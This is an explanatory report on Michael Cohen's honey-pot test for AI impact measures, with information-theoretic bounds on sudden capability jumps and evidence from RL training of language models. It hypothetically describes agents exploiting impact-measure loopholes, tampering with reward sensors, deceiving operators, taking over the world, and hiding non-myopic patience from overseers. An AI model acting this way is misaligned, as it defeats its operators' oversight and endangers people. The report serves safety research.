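# Sudden Jumps in AI Capability, and How Limited Observation Slows an Agent's Learning

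## The question and the safety test that raised it

A sudden jump in AI capability is an increase in what an AI system can do that happens too fast for the people checking the system to notice while it is happening. Such jumps matter for safety because many tests of AI systems depend on a system doing something dangerous badly before it does it well, and on someone seeing the bad attempts. If a system can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding between two checks, no one will see those bad attempts.

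In 2018, Michael Cohen, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI agents, posed the question unusually precisely. His short post "Impact Measure Testing with Honey Pots and Myopia" proposed a way to test one kind of safety device on a potentially dangerous agent without risking human survival. The test works only if the agent's chance of succeeding at a particular plan rises gradually. Cohen thought it would, and he suggested making gradual progress even more likely by limiting what the agent can observe, so that it can learn only a little at a time.

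### The device under test

An agent here is a program that chooses one action after another to collect reward, a score that its designers define. Designers sometimes forget to include things that matter in the score. For example, a robot rewarded only for a clean floor gets no penalty for hitting a vase. An impact measure is a formula that calculates how much an action changes the world. It is meant to cover what the designers forgot by letting them penalise or forbid large changes without listing them.

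Such a formula needs something to compare the world with. According to the survey *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 to compare it with the world in which the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates two design choices, the baseline state and the measure of deviation from it.

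One commenter on Cohen's post asked whether he had a specific measure in mind, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alex Turner had proposed. The thought behind AUP, which *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews, is that a drastic action makes many goals easier or harder to reach, whatever those goals happen to be. So the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals and works out, for each goal *j*, the value *Q<sub>j</sub>*: the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal from here on. The impact of action *a* in situation *s* is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing (∅), divided by their total size:

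$$i = \frac{\sum_j |Q_j(s,a) - Q_j(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_j |Q_j(s,\varnothing)|}$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 4 and 8 has an impact of (6 + 3)/15, or 0.6. An action that reduces both values to zero has an impact of 1. Gains count as much as losses, so an action that raises the values to 20 and 15 has an impact of 1.33. This is why AUP also discourages an agent from amassing power.

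In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), agents with this penalty earned their main reward in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares) while avoiding side effects, even when the auxiliary goals were random. Researchers still build on the measure. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it on the assumption that the designer may have got the main reward wrong. But a gridworld gives an agent few ways to produce the failure that worried Cohen, in which a very capable agent finds a plan that changes the world enormously while the measure barely registers it. No one would want to test the measure on a very capable agent, because if it were broken, they would find out through a catastrophe.

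### Bait for a short-sighted agent

Cohen's answer was to make the agent reveal its intentions while it is still incompetent. His agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about reward within the next *k* time steps. He then added a honey pot, a security term for bait. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but blowing up the moon earns *R*, which is far larger than 1. The agent maximises *r* × [*i* < 1], where *r* is the reward and the bracket equals 1 if the measured impact *i* is below 1 and 0 otherwise.

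If the impact measure works, no plan for blowing up the moon keeps *i* below 1, so the bait is worth nothing and the agent leaves the moon alone. If the measure has a loophole, the agent can collect *R* by finding it. The question is when the agent will try to do so.

A plan's *success probability* is the chance that it reaches its goal when a given agent carries it out. The agent's *best plan* is the one with the highest success probability, given what the agent knows at that moment. A plan to blow up the moon through the loophole with success probability *p* has an expected reward of *p* × *R*. Ordinary behaviour earns at most 1, so the agent tries to blow up the moon once *p* exceeds 1/*R*. (If the agent adds up ordinary rewards over all *k* steps, ordinary behaviour can earn as much as *k*, and the threshold becomes *k*/*R*. A larger *R* cancels the difference.) A commenter asked why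 blowing up the moon should not earn a reward of 1 like everything else. The reason is that with *R* = 1, the agent would wait until its plan was almost certain to succeed.

If *R* = 1,000,000 and the agent's best plan has a success probability of 0.9 in a million, trying it is worth 0.9 and the agent can do better elsewhere. At 1.1 in a million, trying is worth 1.1, so the agent tries it, even though the plan succeeds only about once in 900,000 attempts. A plan that poor is likely to be clumsy too, so the operators have a good chance of spotting it, stopping it and learning that their impact measure is broken. The test still works if the success probability rises fairly unevenly. If it jumps from 0.9 in a million to one in a thousand in a single step, the first attempt still fails 999 times in 1,000. But the test fails if the probability jumps from one in a million to 90%, because the first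 attempt anyone sees is then worth 900,000 to the agent and succeeds nine times in ten.

The test requires a myopic agent. A patient agent whose plan had a one-in-a-million chance of success would wait, because it might have a plan with a 90% chance next year. A myopic agent gets no reward from next year. It can still wait up to *k* steps if it expects its plan to improve in that time, so one commenter suggested replacing the hard cutoff with a reward that shrinks quickly enough that a hasty plan is always worth more than a slightly later one.

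### Why Cohen expected no jump

Cohen made two claims about the leap from one in a million to 90%. One is that the leap seems unlikely even if nobody does anything to prevent it. He offered no argument for this in the post. The claim is about how learning goes in practice, so only evidence from real systems can support or refute it.

He also claims that a small, finite observation space makes the leap less likely. The *observation space* is the set of different signals an agent can receive in one time step, and |*O*| is the number of signals in it. A light that is either on or off gives |*O*| = 2. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels gives 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible signals. Information theory measures information in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. On average, the light can provide at most one bit per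 step, a signal with 256 possible values at most 8, and the image at most 10,000.

A signal changes the agent's probabilities. The probabilities before the observation are its *prior*, those afterwards are its *posterior*, and the reduction in uncertainty from one to the other is the *information gain*. Suppose an agent has one try at opening a door with a four-digit code. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, its best plan starts with a success probability of one in 10,000. If each time step gives the agent the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half the remaining codes, its success probability doubles each step, and it needs about fourteen steps to be sure of the code. Anyone checking at every step would see the probability rising towards certainty. If the agent instead sees a photograph of the code, its success probability goes from one in 10,000 to certainty at once.

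So the mechanism is real, at least for this door. Cohen said that the limit on information holds in expectation. That qualification matters because an agent that guesses a single code and gets a lucky "yes" also goes from one in 10,000 to certainty on a one-bit signal. The claim also covers only what an agent learns from new observations, so an agent may still find a better plan by thinking longer about old ones.

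### Objections from the comments

Several readers thought the proposal was in trouble even if success probability rises smoothly.

One commenter argued that a better impact measure makes the test more dangerous. A more accurate measure has loopholes that are harder to find, so the agent must be more capable before it first tries to exploit one. The commenter pictured operators running the agent repeatedly with more computing power. Cohen replied that he meant a single ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which knows nothing at time step zero and improves by making attempts and receiving rewards. He wrote *t*(*p*) for the first time step at which the agent's best plan has success probability *p*. He conceded that a nearly good measure may make *t*(*p*) later than a terrible one would, but said that whenever *t*(1/*R*) arrives, the plan the agent starts is likely to fail.

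That is right about the moon, but it leaves open what a fairly capable agent does to everyone on Earth before its plan fails. Cohen addressed this himself, assuming that killing everyone is one step in the plan. The agent might deceive its operators and take over the world but fail to blow up the moon, or it might fail to deceive anybody. He thought the deception and takeover looked harder than blowing up the moon, but he added an argument that does not depend on this. Suppose a plan needs A and then B, neither of them trivial, and has a one-in-a-million chance overall. A might have a 50% chance and B one in 500,000, or each might have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Whatever the split, both probabilities should be lower for a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance. If A is the takeover, the operators can therefore make it improbable too by choosing a large enough *R*.

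The "should" there depends on timing. A larger *R* triggers the attempt earlier, when the agent has learned less and is presumably worse at everything, including A. That is plausible for an agent that starts from nothing. The new threshold alone isn't enough, because the agent cares only about the product of the two chances, and a 50% chance of takeover followed by a one-in-500-million chance at the moon would also meet it. The argument also requires the assumption about jumps to hold both for the whole plan and for the takeover alone.

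The same commenter then raised a worse case. Suppose the agent has many plans to destroy the moon, each with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of success, but each also has a larger risk of some outcome that the measure would count as high-impact, so the agent rejects them all. As it grows more capable, it eventually finds a plan for which that risk is low enough, and it acts. That plan might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of destroying the moon and a 99% chance of causing human extinction. Whether this can happen depends on a detail that Cohen's formula doesn't specify. If *i* scores what actually happened, the agent loses at most its ordinary reward when a plan fails, so it has every reason to try early. If *i* scores the plan in advance with its risks included, as AUP scores an action before the agent takes it, the measure could keep the agent from acting until it is dangerous.

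Another objection concerns what counts as blowing up the moon. An agent receives its reward through sensors and software, and for many agents the easiest way to collect *R* would be to feed those sensors a false report of an exploded moon for *k* steps, whether or not the impact measure works. Cohen himself later argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of which events in the world produce their reward. An agent that does this can discover that the false report produces as much reward as the explosion, which lends the objection some support. The possibility of tampering also makes the test harder to interpret. If operators catch the agent doing something odd but tolerable, they can't tell whether it is gaming the impact measure or tampering with a sensor, and they can't safely allow the behaviour that would settle the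 question.

The commenter who raised this last point proposed replacing the moon with a button that sets off one ton of TNT in a desert. If the agent presses it and the TNT explodes, the measure is bad, and nobody gets hurt. The test needs a measure that would forbid such an explosion, a button that is easy to press, and a reward that is very hard to obtain without the blast. Since pressing a button takes no skill, the probability of success is high from the start, and jumps no longer matter. But this test is much easier to pass, because it only shows whether the measure rates one obvious explosion as large. It doesn't show whether a clever agent could find a way around the measure, which is what Cohen wanted to know.

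Myopia also drew criticism, because a myopic agent might build a more powerful agent to advise it, one that stays safe for *k* steps and then causes a catastrophe. The first agent would have no reason to prevent this. It is also unclear how to make an agent myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents that would never trade reward now for reward later, yet still act for the sake of later steps, because they treat their own choice as determining what every agent that reasons the same way will choose. The essay also notes that training an agent on short-term reward may produce short-term thinking but does not guarantee it. This would be a serious failure for Cohen's test, because an agent that was secretly patient would ignore its one-in-a-million chance, and the operators would conclude that their impact measure works.

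### Jumps between what?

A *jump* here is a rise in success probability between two successive checks that is too large for the checks to catch partway. This definition depends on what the checks are, and people who argue about sudden AI progress often have different ones in mind. Cohen and his commenter differed in this way within two comments of each other. One was thinking of a single agent gaining experience, and the other was thinking of repeated runs with increasing computing power.

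Cohen's checks are the learning steps of one agent, and only what the agent has learned changes from one check to the next. Researchers who study the effect of scale instead train separate models of increasing size and compare them, so a jump is a gap between models next to each other in size. The public mostly sees releases. A company puts out one model and, some months later, another that may differ in size, training data, training method and the tools it can use, and evaluators test each one.

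Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to another. Suppose a model's success probability on some task doubles every thousand learning steps. Getting from one in a million to 90% takes about twenty doublings, or 20,000 steps, and anyone watching the training run sees a steady climb. If the whole climb falls between two releases, outsiders see a jump. The reverse can also happen, with scores rising evenly from release to release even though the skill arrived all at once inside each training run. Limiting the observation space directly affects only the change over learning steps. It has no obvious effect on the gap between two models that a company trained separately, on different data, a year apart.

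## Proofs: how far one observation can raise the chance of success

Cohen expected an agent with a small observation space to be less likely to leap from a one-in-a-million chance of success to a 90% chance, but he didn't work out how much less likely. Computer security researchers had already solved nearly the same problem when they worked out how much one observation can help an eavesdropper guess a secret.

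Their result supports Cohen for a single step. On average, one observation multiplies the success probability of an agent's best plan by at most |*O*|, the number of possible signals. With a few hundred possible signals, a single-step jump from one in a million to 90% is very rare. The bound weakens quickly over multiple steps, and it depends on assumptions that real agents may not meet.

### A theorem about leaked secrets

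Eavesdroppers often learn secrets from unintended signals. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the example of SSH, a standard way of logging in to a distant computer. SSH sends each keystroke as soon as it is typed, and the time between keystrokes depends on which keys were pressed. An earlier attack cited there used this timing to cut the number of passwords worth trying by a factor of at least 250.

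That factor is a natural way to measure a leak. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed dividing the chance of guessing the secret after the observation by the chance before it, and taking the logarithm to base 2. A leak that doubles the chance is one bit. The result depends on what the eavesdropper believed beforehand, so later researchers took the largest value over all possible prior beliefs. This maximum is the *min-capacity* of the channel, which is whatever turns secrets into signals.

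Smith's measure assumes an eavesdropper who needs the whole secret in one try, but some get three tries, and some benefit from a close guess. In 2012 Mário Alvim and his co-authors therefore introduced the *gain function*, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every combination of a guess and a true secret. An exact match might score 1, a near miss 0.5 and anything else 0. The eavesdropper makes the guess with the highest expected gain. The *g-leakage* is again the logarithm of a ratio, here the best expected gain after the observation divided by the best expected gain before it.

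Alvim and his co-authors proved that g-leakage never exceeds min-capacity, for any gain function and any prior the eavesdropper might have. Someone who knows only the channel can therefore put an upper bound on the leakage without knowing what the eavesdropper wants or already believes. For this reason, Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, call min-capacity the most robust estimate of leakage.

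Issa and colleagues arrived at the same quantity in a different way. Their *maximal leakage* measures the largest possible increase in the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret, including things the system's designer has never thought of. They proved that the largest factor by which the observation can multiply a guesser's chance is the sum, over all signals, of the highest probability each signal has under any secret. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of this sum.

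Each number in the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most the number of possible signals. A yes-or-no signal can therefore at most double the chance of guessing any secret correctly. If the answer is wrong 10% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9, and the factor falls to 1.8. A camera pointed at a blank wall has a factor of 1 however many pixels it has, because the secret doesn't affect how likely each picture is.

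### From secrets to plans

The theorem applies to an agent when the "secret" is the state of the world, the "guess" is the agent's plan, and the "gain" is the probability of success. Neither Cohen nor Alvim and his co-authors applied it this way. The derivation is original to this report, but the proof is short enough to check in full.

Let *x* stand for a state of the world, *P*(*x*) for the agent's prior, and *g*(plan, *x*) for the chance that a plan succeeds if the world is in state *x*. Before the agent looks, its best plan has success probability

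$$V = \max_{\text{plan}} \sum_x P(x)\, g(\text{plan}, x)$$

Let *V<sub>o</sub>* be the success probability of its best plan after it receives signal *o*. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(o)\, V_o = \max_{\text{plan}} \sum_x P(x)\, P(o \mid x)\, g(\text{plan}, x) \;\le\; V$$

The inequality holds because *P*(*o* | *x*) is a probability and so at most 1, which means that including it can only shrink the sum. Adding this up over all |*O*| signals gives

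$$\sum_o P(o)\, V_o \;\le\; |O|\, V$$

The left side is the agent's average success probability after the observation. It is at most |*O*| times the agent's success probability before the observation.

The middle line means that the agent's best plan before looking can't be worse than betting that the signal will be *o* and following the plan it would choose after seeing *o*. The bet is right with probability *P*(*o*), and the plan then works with probability *V<sub>o</sub>*.

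Some signals reach the limit. If an agent faces 10,000 equally likely door codes and learns the first digit, it has received one of ten possible signals, and its chance of guessing the code rises exactly tenfold.

The chance of a jump follows from the same line. Suppose the success probability is *v* before the observation, and some signal would raise it to *w* or more. That signal must have had a probability of at most *v*/*w*. At most |*O*| signals can do this, so

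$$P(\text{jump from } v \text{ to at least } w) \;\le\; |O| \times \frac{v}{w}$$

For Cohen's leap, *v* is one in a million and *w* is 0.9, so any single signal that produces the leap has a probability of at most one in 900,000. With 256 possible signals, the chance of the leap in one step is at most 256/900,000, or about 0.03%. With 65,536 signals, the limit is about 7%. The limit reaches 100% when |*O*| is about 900,000, and beyond that it no longer restricts the chance of the leap. A black-and-white picture of just twenty pixels has 1,048,576 possible values, which is already more than 900,000.

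An agent that receives only yes-or-no answers needs at least twenty of them before the whole rise can be certain. Ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so the probability of the rise is at most 0.11%. With nineteen answers, it is at most 58%. The same limit applies even if the agent chooses its own questions and bases each one on the answers so far.

Operators usually don't know which dangerous plan to watch for, but the bound on the chance of a jump is the same for a thousand possible goals as for one, provided every goal starts at *v* or below. A jump towards any of them still requires a signal with a probability of at most *v*/*w*, and there are still only |*O*| signals. Issa and colleagues proved the corresponding fact about secrets: maximal leakage is no higher when an eavesdropper waits for the signal before deciding which secret to guess.

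### Steady doubling can look like a jump

Even if each step can multiply the chance of success by only a limited factor, a single step can still raise that chance by many percentage points. Suppose an agent needs a 20-bit password, has one attempt, and learns one bit at each step. Its chance of guessing the rest doubles with each bit, so the last bit raises it from 50% to 100%.

| Bits known | Chance of success |
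|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) |
| 13 | 1 in 128 (0.8%) |
| 16 | 1 in 16 (6%) |
| 18 | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| 19 | 1 in 2 (50%) |
| 20 | certain |

The chance stays below 1% for the first thirteen steps, then rises to certainty over the last seven. It grows by the same factor at every step. The plot is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although on an ordinary scale it looks flat and then rises steeply.

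Which plot matters depends on what the checks can detect. An operator who tests the agent ten times at each step will probably see no success until the sixteenth or seventeenth bit, with only three or four steps left. Cohen's test does much better here because the reward is so large that the agent acts even when success is very unlikely. With *R* at one million, the agent would make its first attempt after learning a single bit, when it still fails more than 99.999% of the time.

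### Why the average amount of information is the wrong limit

Cohen proposed limiting the number of signals, but his argument was about the information an agent gains in expectation. Only a limit on the number of signals gives the protection he wanted.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used average information gain to measure communication. Smith devised an example, repeated by Issa and colleagues, of two channels that show this average can be a very misleading guide to how easily a secret can be guessed. The secret is a 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. The first channel reveals the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise outputs a 1. The second always reveals the first nine bits.

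On average, the first channel gives about 8.17 bits of information and the second gives 9, so by Shannon's measure the second leaks slightly more. But an observer's chance of guessing the secret is slightly more than one in eight after watching the first channel, and about one in 36 quadrillion after watching the second. The average doesn't show that the first channel usually reveals almost nothing but occasionally reveals the whole secret.

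Maximal leakage ranks the two channels correctly, with about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second. Counting possible outputs also ranks them correctly, since the first channel has more than two quintillion and the second has 512.

The same thing can happen to an agent that needs a 20-bit password. Suppose a screen shows the password one time in twenty, at random, and is blank otherwise. The screen gives one bit of information per step on average, but at any given step there is a 5% chance that it raises the agent's chance of success from about one in a million to certainty. A yes-or-no answer also gives at most one bit on average, but the probability that it raises the chance of success that far is at most one in 524,288. A cap of one bit per step on average would allow both the screen and the yes-or-no answer.

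Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is always at least as large as Shannon's information, and that no fixed multiple of Shannon's information is always as large as the leakage. Their proof uses a fair coin and an unreliable report of how it landed. A report that is right 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits of information, but it raises the chance of guessing the coin from 50% to 51%, a leakage of about 0.03 bits. That leakage is about a hundred times the information, and the ratio grows without limit as the report's accuracy approaches 50%.

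### Plans that use later observations

The simplest plans in the derivation are fixed sequences of actions, such as typing a particular code. An agent can also make a plan that depends on what it sees later, such as "wait for the next signal, then type the code it shows". If plans may use all later observations and have no deadline, the limit becomes much tighter.

Whatever the agent would do after each possible signal is then already part of a plan available to it now. The success probability of its best plan is therefore at least as high before looking as it will be, on average, after looking. This means the probability of a jump from *v* to *w* is at most *v*/*w*, however many signals there are. For Cohen's leap, that is one in 900,000. An inequality proved by the mathematician Jean Ville extends this bound from the next step to the agent's entire future.

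This holds even for an observation as useful as a photograph of a door code. An agent that knows the photograph is coming can plan to wait for it and then enter the code. That plan is certain to work, so the agent's success probability is high before the photograph arrives. If the agent instead thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will show it the code, its success probability starts near one in a million, and it will get the photograph about as rarely as it expects. The danger is that an operator will test only whether the agent can open the door today and wrongly conclude that it has no good plan.

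This tighter limit doesn't apply to Cohen's myopic agent, because the agent's window of *k* steps moves forward with time. If *k* is 10, a photograph due in eleven steps is worth nothing to the agent now, but one step later it makes success certain, even if the agent has learned nothing in between. The limit of |*O*| applies to a myopic agent only if each of its plans would do as well started now as started one step later. The strongest guarantee against jumps therefore applies to patient agents, and Cohen's test can't use patient agents.

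### Can one bit do more than one bit's worth of work?

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, once conjectured a different limit: observing n bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimization. He used "optimization" to mean steering the world towards a goal. Suppose the system is given a random goal and an onlooker sees only the outcome. The number of bits of optimization is the number of bits of information about the goal that the onlooker can recover. A system that can set ten switches to any pattern it is given performs ten bits of optimization.

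The conjecture holds in his first example. The outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden random bit, and 1 if it doesn't. A system that can't see the bit has no influence over the outcome, because either action gives 0 half the time. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one observed bit gives one bit of optimization.

Wentworth refuted the conjecture himself, building on other readers' attempts to find counterexamples. Suppose the system can send a million-bit message that the world will carry out exactly, but only if the system also supplies the right 50-bit password. If it has to guess the password, it succeeds about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts, so it averages roughly a billionth of a bit of optimization. If it observes the password first, it performs a million bits of optimization, so observing 50 bits has added almost a million.

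This doesn't contradict the limit of |*O*|. Fifty bits can take 2<sup>50</sup> values, and the chance of getting the message through rose from one in 2<sup>50</sup> to certainty, which is the largest rise the limit allows. The value of getting through has no limit, because a password of the same length could protect a cupboard or a missile silo. Even in Wentworth's first example, where optimization rose from zero bits to one, the chance of getting a chosen outcome only doubled.

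In the discussion, Wentworth also gave an informal argument very close to the proof above. A system that can't see a signal can always guess it and act on the guess, so its performance without the signal is at least its performance with the signal multiplied by the chance of guessing right. One yes-or-no answer therefore can't take an agent from a negligible chance of success to certain success, because guessing the answer would already work at least half the time.

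One commenter thought a hash function might break this rule, because changing one bit of its input changes its output unpredictably. The commenter imagined learning an input one bit at a time while trying to predict the output. All the bits but the last seem worthless because they don't allow a reliable prediction, and the last makes every prediction correct. Another commenter, Yair Halberstadt, replied that someone who knows all but the last bit can act on each of the two possibilities. With only one attempt, the agent can still pick one, compute the output and be right half the time. With two bits missing, it is right at least a quarter of the time.

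A reader, dr_s, objected that the password example was a cheat, because the world mostly doesn't work like a lock. If it did, a small secret gesture could have enormous effects, as in magic. Another reader answered that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, takes few bits and lets people produce huge amounts of food and explosives. In reply, dr_s said that this is knowledge of natural laws, which people needed many experiments to get.

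In a follow-up, dr_s tried to rule out the password example by building a small model world. The world is a long string of bits, and its laws never destroy information, as in physics. Separate parts of the string hold the agent's action, its observation, and the target it wants to change. The attempt failed because locks can exist in such a world, and a single observed bit can still control any number of others. But dr_s found limits that the original example leaves out. The agent has to know the laws that connect the lock to the target. Written out in full, these take more bits than the agent gets to control, though regular laws can be compressed, much as one line of code can replace a thousand repeated instructions. Depending on the laws, the agent may also use up bits that it must have prepared in advance. And if it doesn't know some of the laws, it gradually loses track of the bits it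 does know.

This helps explain why small signals can have large effects. The agent already understands most of the situation, someone has already built the lock, and only the key is missing. A short key then has a large effect, but the agent could also have guessed it. The limit of |*O*| applies only to the key, so we can't use it to tell how much harm will follow once the agent has it.

A version of Wentworth's conjecture is true if optimization means making the world more predictable. *Entropy* measures unpredictability as the average number of bits needed to describe a system's state. A thermostat, for example, lowers the entropy of a room's temperature. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem, which first appeared in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, limits how much entropy a controller can remove. For each bit of information a controller gathers by looking first, it can remove at most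 one more bit of entropy than the best blind controller, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* puts it.

The password example doesn't violate that theorem, because the theorem gives the best blind controller the most favourable starting conditions, including a world where the password is the one the controller would try anyway. This makes the comparison a poor guide to jumps. An agent that doesn't know the password cares about its chances given what it believes about the world, and removing entropy doesn't help an agent that needs one particular outcome.

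### What happens over many steps

The limit of |*O*| applies to one observation between two checks. If the operators check only every *T* steps, the agent can receive any of |*O*|<sup>*T*</sup> sequences of signals between checks. Bordenabe and colleagues combine successive observations in the same way, by multiplying the sets of possible signals. An agent that reads one lower-case letter per step has 26 possible signals. After four letters there are 456,976 possible sequences, and the chance of going from one in a million to 90% can be as high as 51%. After five letters, the limit no longer excludes anything. If an agent reads whole pages between checks, the limit gives operators no protection.

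Checking at every step isn't always enough either. Suppose a lock has a billion possible codes, and the agent tests one code per step on a copy of the lock, learning only "yes" or "no". Each "no" rules out one code and barely changes the agent's chance of guessing the right one next. A "yes" raises that chance to certainty. In 999 out of 1,000 searches, the "yes" comes while more than a million codes remain, so the leap starts from a chance below one in a million. Such a leap is very unlikely at any given step but almost sure to happen at some point in the search.

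A small observation space therefore delays such a leap without preventing it. This doesn't violate the tighter limit for patient agents, because a patient agent's plan to keep searching was certain to succeed from the start. In Cohen's test, a larger reward can make up for a long run. The agent holds back only while its success probability is below 1/*R*, so the chance that it leaps from below 1/*R* to *w* over *T* steps is at most *T*|*O*|/(*Rw*). For a million steps with 256 possible signals, a reward of about 28 billion keeps the chance of a leap to a 90% success probability below 1%. The reward is only a number in a program, so the designer can set it that high, provided the agent meets the other conditions of the proof.

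The condition most likely to fail is calibration, meaning that things the agent considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The proof averages over what the agent thinks it may observe. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a certain lever opens a door, and the lever does open it. Seeing this once raises the agent's chance of success from almost zero to near certainty. The agent considered this observation almost impossible, but anyone who knew the building could have predicted it. An agent that has just begun to learn may hold many beliefs this inaccurate. The limit then describes how often the agent should expect such jumps, but they may happen far more often.

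The limit also holds only if the world stays the same between checks. If a guard unlocks the door, the agent's chance of success can go from negligible to certain without any signal. Bordenabe and colleagues study leaks in programs that change a secret while someone is watching, and show that these leaks can spread to other secrets. In one example, a user has the same password, A, B or C, for two accounts. The user must change the password on one account to a different letter, and an onlooker then sees a letter that isn't the new password. The program never touches the second account, but the onlooker's chance of guessing its password rises from one in three to one in two. This increase is still well within the factor of three that three possible signals allow, because the limit depends on the number of possible signals, not on what they are about.

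The proof assumes the agent instantly finds the best plan its information allows, so it doesn't cover gains from thinking longer about old observations.

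## Training experiments: how much information a large gain needs

Around 2024, developers of large language models began to rely on a kind of training that gives a model thousands of times less information per hour of computing than their earlier training did. The models still got much better at mathematics and programming. This is close to a test of whether a small observation space slows an agent's learning. If it does, an agent that gets very little information per step should improve slowly.

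In principle, a large gain needs little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough for Cohen's jump from one in a million to 90%, and a training run supplies hundreds of thousands. Experiments can show how small a change is enough in practice and what a model must already be able to do before training starts.

### From 16 bits a token to one bit an attempt

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes a complete attempt at a task, such as a maths problem, and a program marks the attempt right or wrong. Training then makes successful attempts more likely.

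In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information each method provides. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of text. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining it is nearer 3, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

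An RL attempt on a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit of information, no matter how many tokens the model writes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000. Ord therefore estimated that RL yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guessed that an attempt takes a million tokens, so the yield is less than one bit per million.

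At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information as RL with 10,000-token attempts, and 3 million times as much as RL with million-token attempts. Ord summarizes the difference as a 1,000- to 1,000,000-fold fall in information per hour of training from pretraining to RL, which corresponds to attempts of roughly 330 to 330,000 tokens.

One bit per attempt is also the best case. The *pass rate* is the measured share of attempts at a task that succeed. If a model's pass rate is *p*, the result of one attempt carries on average

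$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is highest when passing and failing are equally likely. Many RL methods also compare several attempts at the same problem with their average score, so they learn nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same mark.

| Pass rate | Average bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit | Chance that 32 attempts include both a pass and a failure |
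|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 3% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 | 28% |

At a pass rate of one in a million, RL needs about 47,000 attempts on average to gain one bit, so it can hardly begin to improve a plan that almost never works. This average is less reassuring than it looks because, as with the screen that occasionally shows a password, a rare event can carry far more information than a common one. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a failure carries about 0.0014 bits and a success about 10, so the model learns almost nothing for a long time and then learns a lot from one lucky attempt.

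Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may absorb much less information than they allow. Developers could also give marks for partial success, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use, but a model learning a task nearly always benefits from finding out whether it succeeded.

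Ord's best guess, which he did not test, was that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind, for example, found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn. Ord therefore expected fewer surprises like those from GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose users discovered abilities the developers hadn't known about. If he is right, evaluators should look for jumps mainly in the skills developers are training.

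### Large gains from very small changes

If RL gives a model so little information, the resulting change to the model should fit into very little space. John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines made this argument precise and tested it in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

They considered policy gradient methods, the family of RL methods that developers commonly use for language models. After each attempt, such a method changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The change is the product of a direction and a single number. The direction is whatever would make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on the model and the text it wrote. The number, called the *advantage*, measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. So only the advantage can carry information about the scoring rule that the model is trying to satisfy. If *G*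 is the change, *R* is the unknown scoring rule and the advantage can take *B* different values, then

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}) \le \log_2 B$$

The left side is the information the change carries about the rule, given everything that happened earlier in training. For a pass-or-fail mark, *B* is 2, so the limit is one bit.

The test used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and its smallest standard add-on has about 3 million. Thinking Machines trained this add-on on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provide at most 320,000 bits of information. This worked as well as training the entire model. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token, small add-ons did worse than full training on large datasets because they ran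 out of capacity.

The result was the same in a larger experiment with harder problems and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. With add-ons of every size, the model improved along almost the same curve as with full training, and it showed the same behaviors, such as checking its work and going back to try something else.

This is good evidence that RL makes a change simple enough for a small add-on to hold. It doesn't show that every learner gets only one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines pointed out that an agent that learns to predict its observations could learn far more from each attempt. Cohen's limit covers everything the agent observes, so an agent with a pass-or-fail reward and a camera can still learn a lot through the camera.

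A learning step can also provide a lot of information even when each attempt provides little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model from R1's developer, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question. The whole run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. But each step provided 512 marks, far more than the twenty that Cohen's leap needs. So the |*O*| limit doesn't protect even operators who check after every step of such a run. If progress is smooth, there must be another reason, such as the small size of each adjustment.

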